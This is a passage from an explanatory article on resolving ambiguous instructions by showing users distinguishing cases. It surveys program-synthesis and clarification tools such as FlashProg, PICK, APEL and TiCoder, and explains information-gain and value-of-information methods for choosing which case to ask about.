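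*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) uses this idea to build short programs without loops from a set of components. Samanta's lecture slides, *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, describe the procedure. The synthesizer finds a program that fits the known examples, and a solver checks whether another program also fits them but behaves differently. If so, the solver produces a *distinguishing input*, on which the two programs give different outputs. An *oracle*, meaning any source of correct outputs, supplies the right output for that input. The input and its output become a new example, and the process repeats until only one behaviour fits. The resulting program still needs a final check, because the components may be unable to form the right program.

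One application was to work out what deliberately obscured code does. The code itself can be the oracle in that case, since running it gives the output. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) later described a family of such methods as a dialogue between a learner and an oracle, and noted that the oracle may be a human user. The theory assumes that the oracle always answers correctly, which is a strong assumption about people.

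That same year, Mayer, Soares and colleagues, in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, showed distinguishing inputs to ordinary users. Their tool, FlashProg, extracts data from documents. The user highlights a few examples, and FlashProg finds programs that reproduce those highlights. It then compares its preferred program with up to ten alternatives on the rest of the document and prompts the user to resolve the first difference. For instance, someone collecting authors from a bibliography might have to choose between "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards".

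FlashProg takes its cases from the user's own document, so they are realistic and the user has some reason to care about them. But it can't find a difference that doesn't show up in that document. The archiving instruction would have the same problem if no client in Ana's position had written lately. Running the three readings over the mailbox would then miss the most damaging difference between them, and such a client might write next week. An assistant can search the real data first and construct a case if nothing there separates the readings.

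*Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) makes this kind of questioning a standard part of the synthesizer. A component called the hypothesizer compares the remaining candidate programs and generates questions from their differences.

### Tools for users of language models

Mondal and colleagues applied the method to computer networks. A router decides which routes to accept by applying the first matching rule in a list. A language model can correctly write a new rule from an operator's English description, but the description may not make clear where in the list the rule belongs.

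In their example, the new rule accepts certain routes to a block of addresses, and an existing rule rejects every route that originates from network 32. Their prototype, Clarify, uses network analysis software to find a route that matches both rules. The router accepts this route if the new rule comes first and rejects it if the new rule comes last. Clarify shows the operator the route with both outcomes, and the operator picks the right one.

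In Clarify, the candidate readings are the positions where the new rule could go in the list, so it doesn't need a model to generate them. The correct reading is always among the candidates if the new rule is right and at least one position gives the intended behaviour. With 100 overlapping rules there are 101 positions, and a search that halves the remaining positions with each question needs at most seven questions. But the prototype compares only the top and the bottom of the list, and Mondal and colleagues tried it on a small made-up network without real operators. Overlapping rules with conflicting actions are common. They appeared in 69 of the 237 lists of traffic rules that Mondal and colleagues examined in a large cloud network, and 48 of those 69 lists had more than 20 overlaps.

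PICK, from Shriram Krishnamurthi's group at Brown University, covers a wider range of tasks. It works with regular expressions (patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others), access rules, and a logic for sequences of events. In all of these languages, a computer can represent the set of cases that candidate A accepts and candidate B doesn't, and draw examples from it, so PICK can calculate the difference between two candidates directly.

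Prasad and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pattern that matches Unix file paths. A model writes four candidate patterns, and PICK shows the user strings on which the candidates disagree, two strings at a time.

| String | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| ../a/ | reject | accept | reject | accept | accept |
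| /a | accept | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| // | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |

PICK drops a candidate only after two answers contradict it, so a single slip by the user doesn't eliminate the right one. It drops R3 after the second string, R2 after the third and R1 after the fourth, which leaves R4. The user never has to read a regular expression. For access rules, the cases also stay short however long the policy grows, because each is still a person's request to do something to a resource.

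A case that separates the candidates can still be a poor question. Prasad and colleagues point out that the date 10-10-2012 may be an ideal test of two patterns but doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first, while 22-04-2012 makes the order obvious. PICK therefore uses cases suggested by a language model as well as cases it calculates. An assistant could also calculate several separating cases and have the model choose the easiest to understand.

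### Random and prompted cases

When an assistant has programs but no suitable solver, it can generate many inputs and keep those on which the programs' outputs differ. In *BACE* (2026), a language model receives two programs and the tests that both pass, then writes a script to generate more inputs that target likely differences. The system runs both programs on these inputs and keeps one on which their outputs differ. *DIFUZZI* also has a model write the input generator, but then uses a fuzzer, a program that varies inputs automatically and favours those that reach new parts of the code. Before the search, it tries the generator on 100 random sequences to check that the inputs are valid, since an assistant without such a check might ask about an impossible case, such as a date in the 13th month of the year.

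Random search works poorly when the readings differ only in a narrow range. In the shipping example, if the assistant draws members' orders evenly between $0 and $1,000, only 1.25% of them fall between $50 and $62.50. The chance that 100 random orders all miss that range is 0.9875¹⁰⁰, or about 28%. A solver would find the range at once, and a model given both readings would probably try prices near $50.

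A third option is to ask a model directly for cases that separate the readings. In *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*, Nandan and Kumar (2025) gave a model a function's description and asked for inputs that "discover potential ambiguities". They added inputs from a tool that analyses the possible paths through a program. To test this, they first listed the reasonable readings of six beginner programming tasks, then checked how many wrong readings the inputs separated from the intended one.

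On three tasks with two to four readings each, the inputs separated all the readings. On three harder tasks with 16 readings each, they separated 94% or more on average, but one of these tasks, "Find the first vowel in s", had a serious failure that the average doesn't show. The intended reading was the vowel that comes first in the alphabet, and its closest rival was the vowel that comes first in the word. The inputs separated these two in only 12% of runs, and 95% of runs ended with a program for the rival.

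The word "ocean" would have separated the two readings, because the answer is "a" under one and "o" under the other. But the prompt contained only the description and its examples, not the two readings. A model that sees both readings has a much easier task, and the assistant can run both on the case it suggests to check that the answers differ. The model in the study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, is also well behind current ones.

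### When the procedure fails

The most serious failure is leaving the correct reading out of the candidates. Prasad and colleagues tested this with a request for a pattern that matches valid dates, offering four candidates that were all wrong. Of 50 people who saw only the patterns, 13 realised that none was correct, 5 were unsure and 32 chose a wrong one. The most popular choice accepted 31 April and rejected 31 January. Among people who judged example dates with PICK, 66% to 70% correctly eliminated every candidate.

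An empty list is therefore a useful warning, though it can be a false alarm. In the study of access rules, where a correct candidate was always present, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the comparison group to eliminate every candidate. They may have misjudged some cases or changed their minds about what the rule meant. The assistant should show users their earlier answers before it concludes that a reading is missing. If it needs new candidates, it can test them against those answers, as PICK does, so the user doesn't have to start again.

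Sometimes the assistant has no sign that it has missed a reading. Suppose the shop owner meant that shipping is free if the amount the customer pays, *including tax*, is at least $50. With 8% tax, the member's $60 order comes to $51.84, so the owner says shipping is free. The assistant concludes that the $50 refers to the price before the discount. The mistake appears only with an order such as $52, which comes to $44.93 after the discount and tax, so the owner would charge for shipping while P1 would make it free.

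Showing the user a few more cases after only one reading remains can catch this. PICK can continue with examples that the last candidate accepts and examples that it rejects. The assistant should also let the user reject all the outcomes it offers. FlashProg includes "nothing" among its choices, and it lets the user supply an example by hand because the choices may omit the right output. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* treats the completeness of the list as something to evaluate separately.

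Readings can also share a mistake. HumanEval/135 asks for the largest position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. In Dai and colleagues' sample of 30 specifications, the largest group, with eight members, wrongly allowed −1 even when a valid position existed. Only five specifications were correct. An assistant that used the size of each group as the probability of its reading would have favoured the wrong one.

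The samples included the correct version, and a list such as [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] separates it from the faulty one. The answer should be 1, but the faulty specification also allows −1. If all 30 samples had contained the mistake, no disagreement among them could have revealed it. Using two languages doesn't remove this danger, because Dai and colleagues built both from the same samples. Wrong acceptances made up 38.9% of their method's failures. In most of those cases, the initial samples contained no correct specification and tended to agree more than usual. So when a complicated instruction produces no disagreement, the AI should still run a few ordinary test cases and show the user the results.

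When the readings are programs, the assistant can easily check whether a case separates them by running them on it. It should do this for every case a model proposes. If the outputs match, it discards the case and tries again.

Finally, the readings may differ only in something the user doesn't care about. One of Nandan and Kumar's tasks was to find the position of the smallest digit in a string. If the string has no digits, one reading returns −1 and another returns the string's length. The difference matters if other software relies on the result, but not if every string will contain a digit. Replies such as "either" or "that never happens" are signs that the user doesn't care about the difference. Before asking, an assistant can check whether the case occurs in the user's data and estimate how much harm a wrong choice would do. It can also ignore differences in layout or order unless the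 instruction mentions them.

### When no program can run the readings

The method is harder to apply to database queries than to the simplest formal languages. No general procedure can decide whether one query's results always include another's. The results also depend on the database, so a user may have to check a large table to judge one case. Prasad and colleagues left databases out of PICK for these reasons, though they note that another tool, APEL, searches for cases that separate queries.

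Free-text instructions also have no interpreter, that is, no program that can take a reading and a report and return the one correct edit. For example, "Make this report more professional" could mean removing the jokes, or it could mean fixing the grammar and layout. A model that edits the report twice under the same reading will produce two versions with different wording. So if it edits the report once under each reading, much of the difference between the versions may come from chance rather than from the readings.

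The assistant can reduce this problem by comparing decisions instead of whole texts. Under the first reading, it should cut a well-punctuated joke from the opening paragraph, and under the second it can keep it, so the assistant can ask, "Should I cut the joke in the opening?" Some instructions can also be turned into explicit rules that a computer can apply, as Vernie and Grabmair do with laws. The archiving instruction is an example, because each of its readings depends on dates, senders and replies.

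For the rest, a language model has to work out what each reading implies. It should get one reading and one case at a time, without the rival readings, and choose from a fixed list of actions. Otherwise it may exaggerate the difference, because the prompt would reveal that the assistant is looking for one.

Even then, errors by the model can create false separating cases. Suppose it must choose between two actions and misapplies a reading 10% of the time, with independent errors. Two readings that really agree on a case will then appear to disagree with probability

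2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If the assistant tries 20 cases on which the readings agree, it can expect between three and four false separations. Applying each reading three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8% and the chance of a false separation from 18% to about 5.4%. Repetition helps less if the model keeps misunderstanding the reading in the same way, in which case a second model may be a better check.

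## Choosing which case to show first

An assistant that has found several separating cases must choose which to show first. The order matters because users may answer only one or two questions before they lose patience. In the email example, the assistant could start with Ana's message or Ben's. The better choice depends on whether the assistant is trying to identify the right reading quickly or avoid the worst mistakes.

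### Halving the possibilities

In active learning, the candidate readings would be called *hypotheses*, meaning rules the teacher might have in mind. Each answer rules out the hypotheses that conflict with it. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called the remaining set the *version space*. For the email instruction, the version space starts as A, B and C, and shrinks to B and C if the user says that Ben's old email should stay.

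Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that can ask about examples they make up. In a *membership query*, the learner presents one example and asks whether the unknown rule covers it. In one illustration, the rule is that the first of two poker hands beats the second. The learner shows a hand with a pair of twos and then a hand with a pair of jacks, and the teacher says no. A separating case with a yes-or-no answer is a membership query on which the hypotheses disagree.

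How fast the version space shrinks depends on how evenly each question divides it. Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses. If four predict "yes" and four predict "no", either answer leaves four, and two more even splits leave one. If only one predicts "yes", the answer will probably be "no" and leave seven. Since *k* yes-or-no answers can tell apart at most 2ᵏ hypotheses, singling out one of N takes about log₂ N questions when every split is even, or about 10 for a thousand hypotheses and 20 for a million.

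Sometimes no case splits the remaining readings evenly. Angluin considers rules that each cover exactly one string of *n* zeros and ones. A "no" about one string eliminates only the rule for that string, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions, or 1,023 when *n* is 10. An assistant told to "archive the email from that client" would be in the same position if it had 1,024 clients on file, so it should ask for the client's name instead.

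Angluin also describes a way to halve the hypotheses without finding an even split. The learner proposes a complete rule that covers every example covered by more than half of the remaining hypotheses. The teacher either accepts the rule or gives an example that it gets wrong. That example rules out at least half of the hypotheses, because the majority was wrong about it. An assistant could do something similar by previewing what it would archive under most of its readings and inviting corrections, though the user would have to find the mistake.

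There are often too many hypotheses to list, so *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposes working with a sample. The learner trains an even number of "students" on the same examples, each drawn at random from the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit those examples. It then asks about an input that half of the students classify one way and half the other. A question that halves the version space yields exactly 1 bit of information, and larger committees come closer to that. The programs that ClarifyGPT samples resemble this committee, but ClarifyGPT uses their disagreement to detect an ambiguity, not to pick the most informative input.

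Seung and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a guessing game. The teacher thinks of a number between 0 and 1, and the learner guesses numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. If the learner always guesses the midpoint of the remaining interval, ten answers shrink the interval to less than a thousandth. Ten random guesses leave about a sixth on average, because later guesses increasingly fall outside the interval, where the learner already knows the answer.

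The learner screens random inputs until one splits the committee, which takes longer as the students come to agree. Seung and colleagues note that methods which construct the question directly may reduce this delay. A solver that calculates a separating case is one such method.

### Expected information gain

Readings are seldom equally likely, so counting them is not enough. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each reading after an answer:

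P(reading | answer) = P(reading) × P(answer | reading) / P(answer)

Here P(answer | reading) is the probability that the user would give this answer if the reading were right. If users never make mistakes, it is either 1 or 0. Suppose again that readings A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the user says to keep Ben's old email. Under A the assistant would archive it, so A's probability falls to 0. Under B and C it would keep the email, so the answer had a probability of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and B rises to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and C to 0.4. Real users make mistakes, so an assistant should use values between 0 and 1, which let one answer make a reading less likely without eliminating it.

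The assistant doesn't know the answer before it asks, but it can average over the possible answers. The *expected information gain* of a case is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

EIG(case) = H(readings) − Σ P(answer) × H(readings | answer)

H is the entropy, as before, and the sum runs over the possible answers. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the measure to a 1956 paper by Lindley on choosing scientific experiments.

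The three readings start with an entropy of 1.49 bits. With error-free answers, the two cases compare as follows.

| Case | Answer | Probability | Readings left | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's old email | archive | 0.5 | A | 0 bits |
| Ben's old email | keep | 0.5 | B (0.6), C (0.4) | 0.97 bits |
| Ana's email | archive | 0.3 | B | 0 bits |
| Ana's email | keep | 0.7 | A (0.71), C (0.29) | 0.86 bits |

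On average, Ben's case leaves 0.49 bits and Ana's leaves 0.60, so Ben's gains 1 bit and Ana's 0.88.

*Information-theoretic User Interaction* shows that when answers are error-free, the expected gain equals the entropy of the answer, which is simpler to calculate. The best question is therefore the one whose answer the assistant is least able to predict. The answer about Ben is equally likely to go either way, so its expected gain is 1 bit. The answer about Ana is 70% likely to be "keep", so its expected gain is 0.88 bits.

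If the assistant keeps asking until one reading remains, it needs 1.5 questions on average when it starts with Ben's case and 1.7 when it starts with Ana's. Ben's case is the better start if the aim is to identify the reading with the fewest questions.

Picking the most informative question each time does not always give the shortest series of questions. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* shows that finding the plan with the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Its method therefore chooses one question at a time.

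### The most informative case may not be the most valuable

Expected information gain weights all confusions equally, but in the earlier loss table, confusing B with another reading gives a loss of 10, while confusing A with C gives a loss of only 1. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to act on A, with an expected loss of 3.2.

Suppose the assistant shows Ana's case first. If the user says "archive", the reading must be B and the loss is 0. If the user says "keep", the assistant acts on A. The correct reading could still be C, but confusing the two causes only a small loss, which averages 0.29. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.2.

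Ben's case has a higher expected loss. If the user says "archive", the reading must be A and the loss is again 0. If the user says "keep", the assistant still has to choose between B and C, and confusing those two causes the largest loss. Its best option is B, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. The chance of "keep" is one half, so the expected loss for Ben's case is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0.

| | Ben's case | Ana's case | Both together |
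|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1.00 bits | 0.88 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Expected loss after the answer | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value of asking | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Ana's case gives less information but is two and a half times as valuable, because it tests the reading that could do the most damage. If the burden of an interruption is 2, the assistant should ask about Ana but not Ben. Showing both emails in one question would settle which reading is right, but it adds only 0.2 to the value of showing Ana's alone, so it is worth doing only if the second email adds less than 0.2 to the user's effort.

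Experiments with language models have had similar results. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, a system that chooses questions by their value, much as Dong and colleagues' procedure does. They compared it with a version that maximises information gain and one that asks until its uncertainty falls below a threshold. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, both alternatives were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

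Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the simulated user correct wrong answers. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR then reduced the total number of questions and corrections, while the others increased it. The results support choosing by value, but they don't test how people respond to cases that separate two readings, because all of these users were language models and the questions were ordinary clarifying questions.

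REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which can make an assistant stop asking too early. Suppose there are four equally likely readings, a mistake loses 4 points, and each question carries a penalty of 1.2 points. A guess loses 3 points on average. One yes-or-no question lowers that by only 1 point, so the assistant won't ask. But two questions that each halve the remaining readings would lower the expected loss by all 3 points for a total penalty of 2.4, so the assistant should have asked both. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that maximising information gain one step at a time has a similar weakness, because a question that reveals little may be needed to reach a more informative one. With only a few readings, an assistant can check pairs of questions before it decides not to ask.

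### Scoring questions against sampled solutions

These calculations need a list of possibilities and a prediction of how each would answer each question. A language model can supply both. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, suspected that models are better at solving problems than at judging which question would be most useful. Their method therefore scores each question against a sample of solutions:

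1. Sample several solutions that fit the request so far.
2. Sample several candidate questions.
3. Work out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one.
4. Score each question by the entropy of those answers, minus any cost of asking.
5. Ask the question with the highest score.
6. Add the answer to the request and start again.

If 10 of 20 sampled solutions imply "yes" and 10 imply "no", the question scores 1 bit. If 19 imply "yes" and 1 implies "no", it scores 0.29 bits. The method counts every sampled solution equally because the solutions to which a model assigns the highest probability may not be the ones this user wants.

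Kobalczyk and colleagues first tried this on a ten-round game of 20 questions with a secret animal. At each turn, the method sampled 20 animals and five questions. After ten answers, the guessing model ranked its ten best guesses. The right animal scored 10 if it came first and 0 if it was missing. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the method averaged 6.2, compared with 5.1 when the model itself chose the best of its five questions and 4.9 when it wrote only one. With the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the scores in the same order were 6.8, 6.6 and 5.5, so the method's advantage over letting the model choose fell from 1.1 points to 0.2.

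A version that weighted the animals by the model's own probabilities scored 4.1 and 6.0, worse than equal weighting with both models. So the assistant may choose the wrong case if figures such as the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the email example come from how readily a model produces each reading.

The sample also has to be varied. When Kobalczyk and colleagues asked the model for a "diverse, and representative" set of ten animals, the average score of a fixed collection of questions rose from 0.46 to 0.57, which suggests that the animals covered more of the possibilities. With 30 animals, the instruction made little difference. The researchers also had to remove animals that contradicted earlier answers. The model suggested more of these as the number of answers grew.

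The second experiment is closer to showing separating cases. The task was to write a program from a short description, and the questions were concrete tests. In the binary form, the model proposed an input and an output and asked whether the output was correct. In the open form, it proposed only an input and asked for the correct output. A reference program, rather than a person, answered the questions. The figures below show the percentage of generated programs that were correct after four questions, first without scoring and then with it.

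| Test set and model | Binary questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.8 → 85.6 | 75.9 → 85.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 → 81.5 | 83.5 → 83.8 |
| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 → 71.3 | 69.7 → 77.3 |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 62.9 → 75.3 | 75.1 → 87.2 |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that scoring helps less with more capable models. This is true on HumanEval, where the gain from scoring binary questions fell from 14.8 percentage points to 1.9. But on APPS, a set of harder problems, the gain rose from 8.9 to 12.4. This may be because GPT-4o-mini had more room to improve on APPS, where it solved only about 35% of the tasks before asking anything, compared with about 70% on HumanEval. So a more capable model may still benefit from scoring on tasks it finds hard.

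The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from resolving ambiguity. The researchers selected tasks that the models sometimes failed, and a worked example can help a weak programmer even when the description is clear. Both models are also much weaker than current ones.

Open questions usually did better than binary ones because they can separate more than two groups of programs. If the solutions are equally likely, a question that divides them evenly among *n* answers yields log₂ *n* bits of information. The assistant could list every solution and ask which is right, but the user would have to examine them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend questions with a few possible answers that divide the solutions evenly.

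Several papers use the same principle. *CLAIM* (2026) has several models answer a request before and after a simulated clarification and chooses the question that most reduces the disagreement among their answers. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) applies the principle to image search. Given a photo and a requested change, the system might ask whether the background should stay the same, if the answer would divide the remaining images evenly.

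Scoring takes many calls to the model. In the animal game, 20 solutions and five questions require 20 + 5 + 100 = 125 calls per turn, compared with one for a model that just writes a question. Some researchers avoid these extra calls by training a model to produce informative questions directly. It is unclear how widely such training transfers. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* reports that it transferred to new domains and to a different task, but *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) found no comparable transfer between its tasks.

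### APEL and the small database

The most thorough test of chosen cases on people is in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022). It describes APEL, a system meant to let people who can't program pick the right query in SQL, the standard database language. APEL shows them a small invented database with a question in English and asks which of several answers is correct.

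One of the English questions is "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." A faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. The mistake is easy to miss in the code. But suppose Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat. The query returns "Alice", though neither student has both pets, so anyone who reads the tiny database can reject the query.

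For each English question, the language model Codex generated thousands of candidate queries. APEL grouped the queries that gave the same results on 1,000 random databases and kept the 16 most common groups. It used each group's share of the samples as its starting probability.

APEL then looks for a database that is both informative and small. Random generation can easily produce a large database on which the queries disagree, but a large database is hard to read. APEL generates many large databases, keeps the one with the highest expected information gain, and shrinks it by removing a random 5% of the records at a time. If a removal makes the database less informative, APEL tries up to 20 others and then keeps the least damaging. It then picks the most informative version with at most 30 records. It runs the whole search three times, chooses the best result, and deletes any tables and columns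 that none of the queries mention.

In a simulation where every answer was correct, APEL raised accuracy from 72% for Codex alone to 91%, using at most three small databases per question, with about 10 records in total. The sample databases that came with the data averaged 33,295 records. A single one of those gave 86% accuracy, compared with 81% for a single small one, so shrinking the database lost some information but made it small enough for a person to read.

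For the human study, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. The students watched a 12-minute video tutorial and then worked on 240 English questions, choosing among up to six answers or "none of the above". On average, 2.5 students worked on each question, and each student saw 1.84 databases of about eight records for each question.

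| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| Students using APEL | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Original experts | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Right query among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

The students matched the database experts who originally wrote the queries, though the students had help from Codex and the experts did not. APEL helped most on medium and hard questions. On easy ones, Codex was already right most of the time.

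The last row of the table shows the highest accuracy possible with the given candidates. It is 88% overall because none of the candidates was correct for 12% of the English questions, so no choice of database could have led APEL to the right query. The students' mistakes account for at least part of the gap between 75% and 88%, since they chose the correct answer only 72% of the time. For the hardest English questions, the highest possible accuracy was 69%, so a better list of candidates would help there as much as better questions for the students.

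The comparison with the experts could favour APEL, because two of the researchers used APEL itself to decide which queries were correct. They changed 61 of the original 240, and using APEL would expose the kinds of mistakes that small databases reveal. However, the researchers kept the original query when the question was ambiguous, and the lead creator of the original dataset endorsed the changes.

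Many of the errors they found involved details that a person might not think to specify. For "Who is the youngest person?", the original query returned one person even if two were equally young, while people preferred to see both. For a list of singers and how many concerts each had given, the original query left out singers who had given none. A database with a tie, or with a singer who has no concerts, reveals the difference.

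### Cases that people cannot answer

A case that is ideal in theory may be useless as a question if the system can't present it realistically. Angluin described this problem in 1988. An expert can judge cases that a learning system generates, but if the cases are X-rays of possible tumours, it may be hard to generate a realistic image with just the features the question is about. Angluin thought questions in a more general description language might then be more reasonable.

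Baum and Lang first tested a question-asking method on artificial neural networks, with another network answering the questions. A network will classify any input, however strange. In 1992, Lang and Baum reported an attempt to use the method with people answering instead. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) recounts that the task was to recognise handwritten digits, and that the method typically asked about a blur midway between a "5" and a "7". The attempt failed because people's answers were too inconsistent.

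The blur arose because hypotheses about digits disagree most near the boundary between one digit and another, which is also where people are least sure. The same would happen with the vague word "clients" in the email instruction. The company that had one trial call last spring is a borderline case, so it separates the possible cut-offs well, but the user may not have decided whether it counts.

The danger is smaller when the readings are distinct, because they disagree over a wide range of cases and the assistant can choose a clear one. Readings A and B treat Ana's new message differently whether the user last wrote to her 31 or 60 days ago. The 60-day case is clearer because it raises only the question the assistant wants to ask, whereas a gap of 31 days might also make the user wonder how to count days.

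The formula for expected information gain can take this into account if P(answer | reading) reflects how reliably people answer. A blur that people label at random provides no information, because each answer is equally likely under every hypothesis. In the email example, Ben's story has two threads and three dates, so it is more complicated than Ana's. If the user would answer correctly 95% of the time about Ana but only 90% about Ben, Ana's case yields 0.62 bits and Ben's 0.53, so Ana's is the better one to show even by information gain alone.

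Another remedy is to use real cases, as FlashProg does. Freund, Seung and colleagues contrasted learners that construct their own inputs with learners that receive a stream of natural inputs and ask only about the informative ones.

To make invented cases more natural, APEL copies individual values from a real database, sometimes with small changes. It starts from existing records where it can, because people were confused by a table that put the United States in Asia. It avoids giving two people the same name if names are unique in the real data. It also favours databases that give the queries several values to work through, because students were puzzled when asked for the highest value in a list of one. If no database meets these restrictions and also makes the queries return different results, APEL relaxes some of the restrictions step by step. It seems sensible for an assistant to try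 natural cases first too, and turn to odd ones only if those fail, because sometimes only an odd case, such as two students called Alice, can reveal the difference between two readings.

Small and natural cases can still be tiring. Some students in the APEL study found the work boring, and a few questions required sums such as 170,115 + 50,456. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the number of records is only a crude measure of effort. They suggest estimating effort from how long people take to answer, and choosing questions by value divided by effort. They also describe measuring value by the fall in expected loss instead of entropy, but they tested neither idea.

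Dividing benefit by effort makes the best use of annotators' time when they have thousands of questions. An assistant with one instruction to clarify should subtract the effort instead. Suppose Ana's case takes the user 1 unit of effort and showing both emails takes 1.1. Ana's case has the higher ratio (3.0 against 2.9), but showing both emails has the higher net benefit (2.1 against 2.0).

Angluin and colleagues responded to the failure with the digits by letting the teacher say "I don't know". In one version of their theory, the final rule may classify those examples either way, because if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the rule calls it. This is reasonable for a blurred digit but not always for an instruction. A user who is unsure whether to archive Ana's message may still be upset to lose it. In that case, the assistant should leave the message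 where it is or try an easier case that separates the same readings.

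## Putting the case to the user and using the answer

Once the assistant has chosen a case, it has to word the question. Ana wrote yesterday, and the user last wrote to her 40 days ago. After describing this, the assistant can ask in four formats:

- The user supplies the outcome: "What should I do with Ana's email?"
- The user accepts or rejects a proposed outcome: "I would archive Ana's email. Is that right?"
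- The user picks an outcome: "Should Ana's email go to the archive or stay in the inbox?"
- The user picks a rule: "Did you mean emails you haven't answered (Ana's stays), clients you haven't written to (Ana's goes), or threads that have gone quiet (Ana's stays)?"

An email can only go or stay, so the assistant learns the same thing whether the user supplies the outcome, accepts a proposed one or picks one from a list. These formats differ in how much effort they take and how strongly their wording suggests an answer. Having the user pick a rule can also decide between readings A and C, but Ana's email stays under both, so the user has to choose between them from their descriptions alone.

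The formats differ more when a case has many possible outcomes. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user may want one copy of each number, [1, 2, 3, 4], or only the numbers that never repeat, [1, 3, 4]. A third possibility is keeping the last copy of each number instead of the first, [1, 3, 2, 4]. If the assistant proposes [1, 2, 3, 4] and the user says no, two readings remain. A user who types the right list, or picks it from the three, settles the question. If the readings are equally likely, the full answer gives 1.58 bits of information and a yes or no gives 0.92 on average.

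But a user who has to supply the list must also work it out, and may make a mistake.

### Accepting an output or supplying one

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, compared these two formats using a tool called TiCoder. A language model writes many candidate programs for a request, along with tests that each pair an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and scores each test by how evenly it splits the programs:

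score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and the programs that fail it. If 50 programs pass and 50 fail, the test scores 1. If 10 pass and 90 fail, it scores 0.11, and if they all pass, it scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. If the user accepts it, TiCoder removes the programs that fail, and if the user rejects it, TiCoder removes the programs that pass. In another version, the user also supplies the right output, and TiCoder removes every program that gives a different one.

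Fifteen people, six from industry and nine from academia, tried both versions. Each worked on three small Python tasks and had to say which of five programs, if any, was correct. A language model had written the four faulty programs, and the fifth was the reference solution that came with the task. Participants saw the programs immediately on one task, first accepted or rejected two tests on another, and first supplied the outputs for two tests on the remaining one. Correct answers removed one or two programs.

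| | No tests | Accept or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The only statistically significant difference in correctness was between 0.40 and 0.84. Both kinds of test significantly reduced the cognitive load participants reported, but the differences in time could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that accepting a test works better than supplying the output.

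It does show how people can supply a wrong output. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3, the first gap inside the list.

Some of the gain from tests may come from having fewer programs to inspect. Someone picking one of five programs at random would be right 20% of the time, compared with 25% to 33% after TiCoder had removed one or two. Being able to run the tests while checking the code may also have helped. Because the comparison group got no question, the study can't show whether a test works better than a question in words. The researchers also told participants what the code should do, so the study measured how well people check code against a known goal and didn't test how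 well an assistant discovers what they want.

In simulations, supplying the output worked better. Fakhoury and colleagues used a correct reference program to stand in for an ideal user and measured how often TiCoder's top-ranked program was right. The figures below are for GPT-4-turbo on two sets of short Python tasks.

| | No questions | One accept/reject | One supplied output | Five accept/reject | Five supplied outputs |
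|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 69.8% | 80.7% | 83.9% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| HumanEval | 62.6% | 78.4% | 82.2% | 81.3% | 83.8% |

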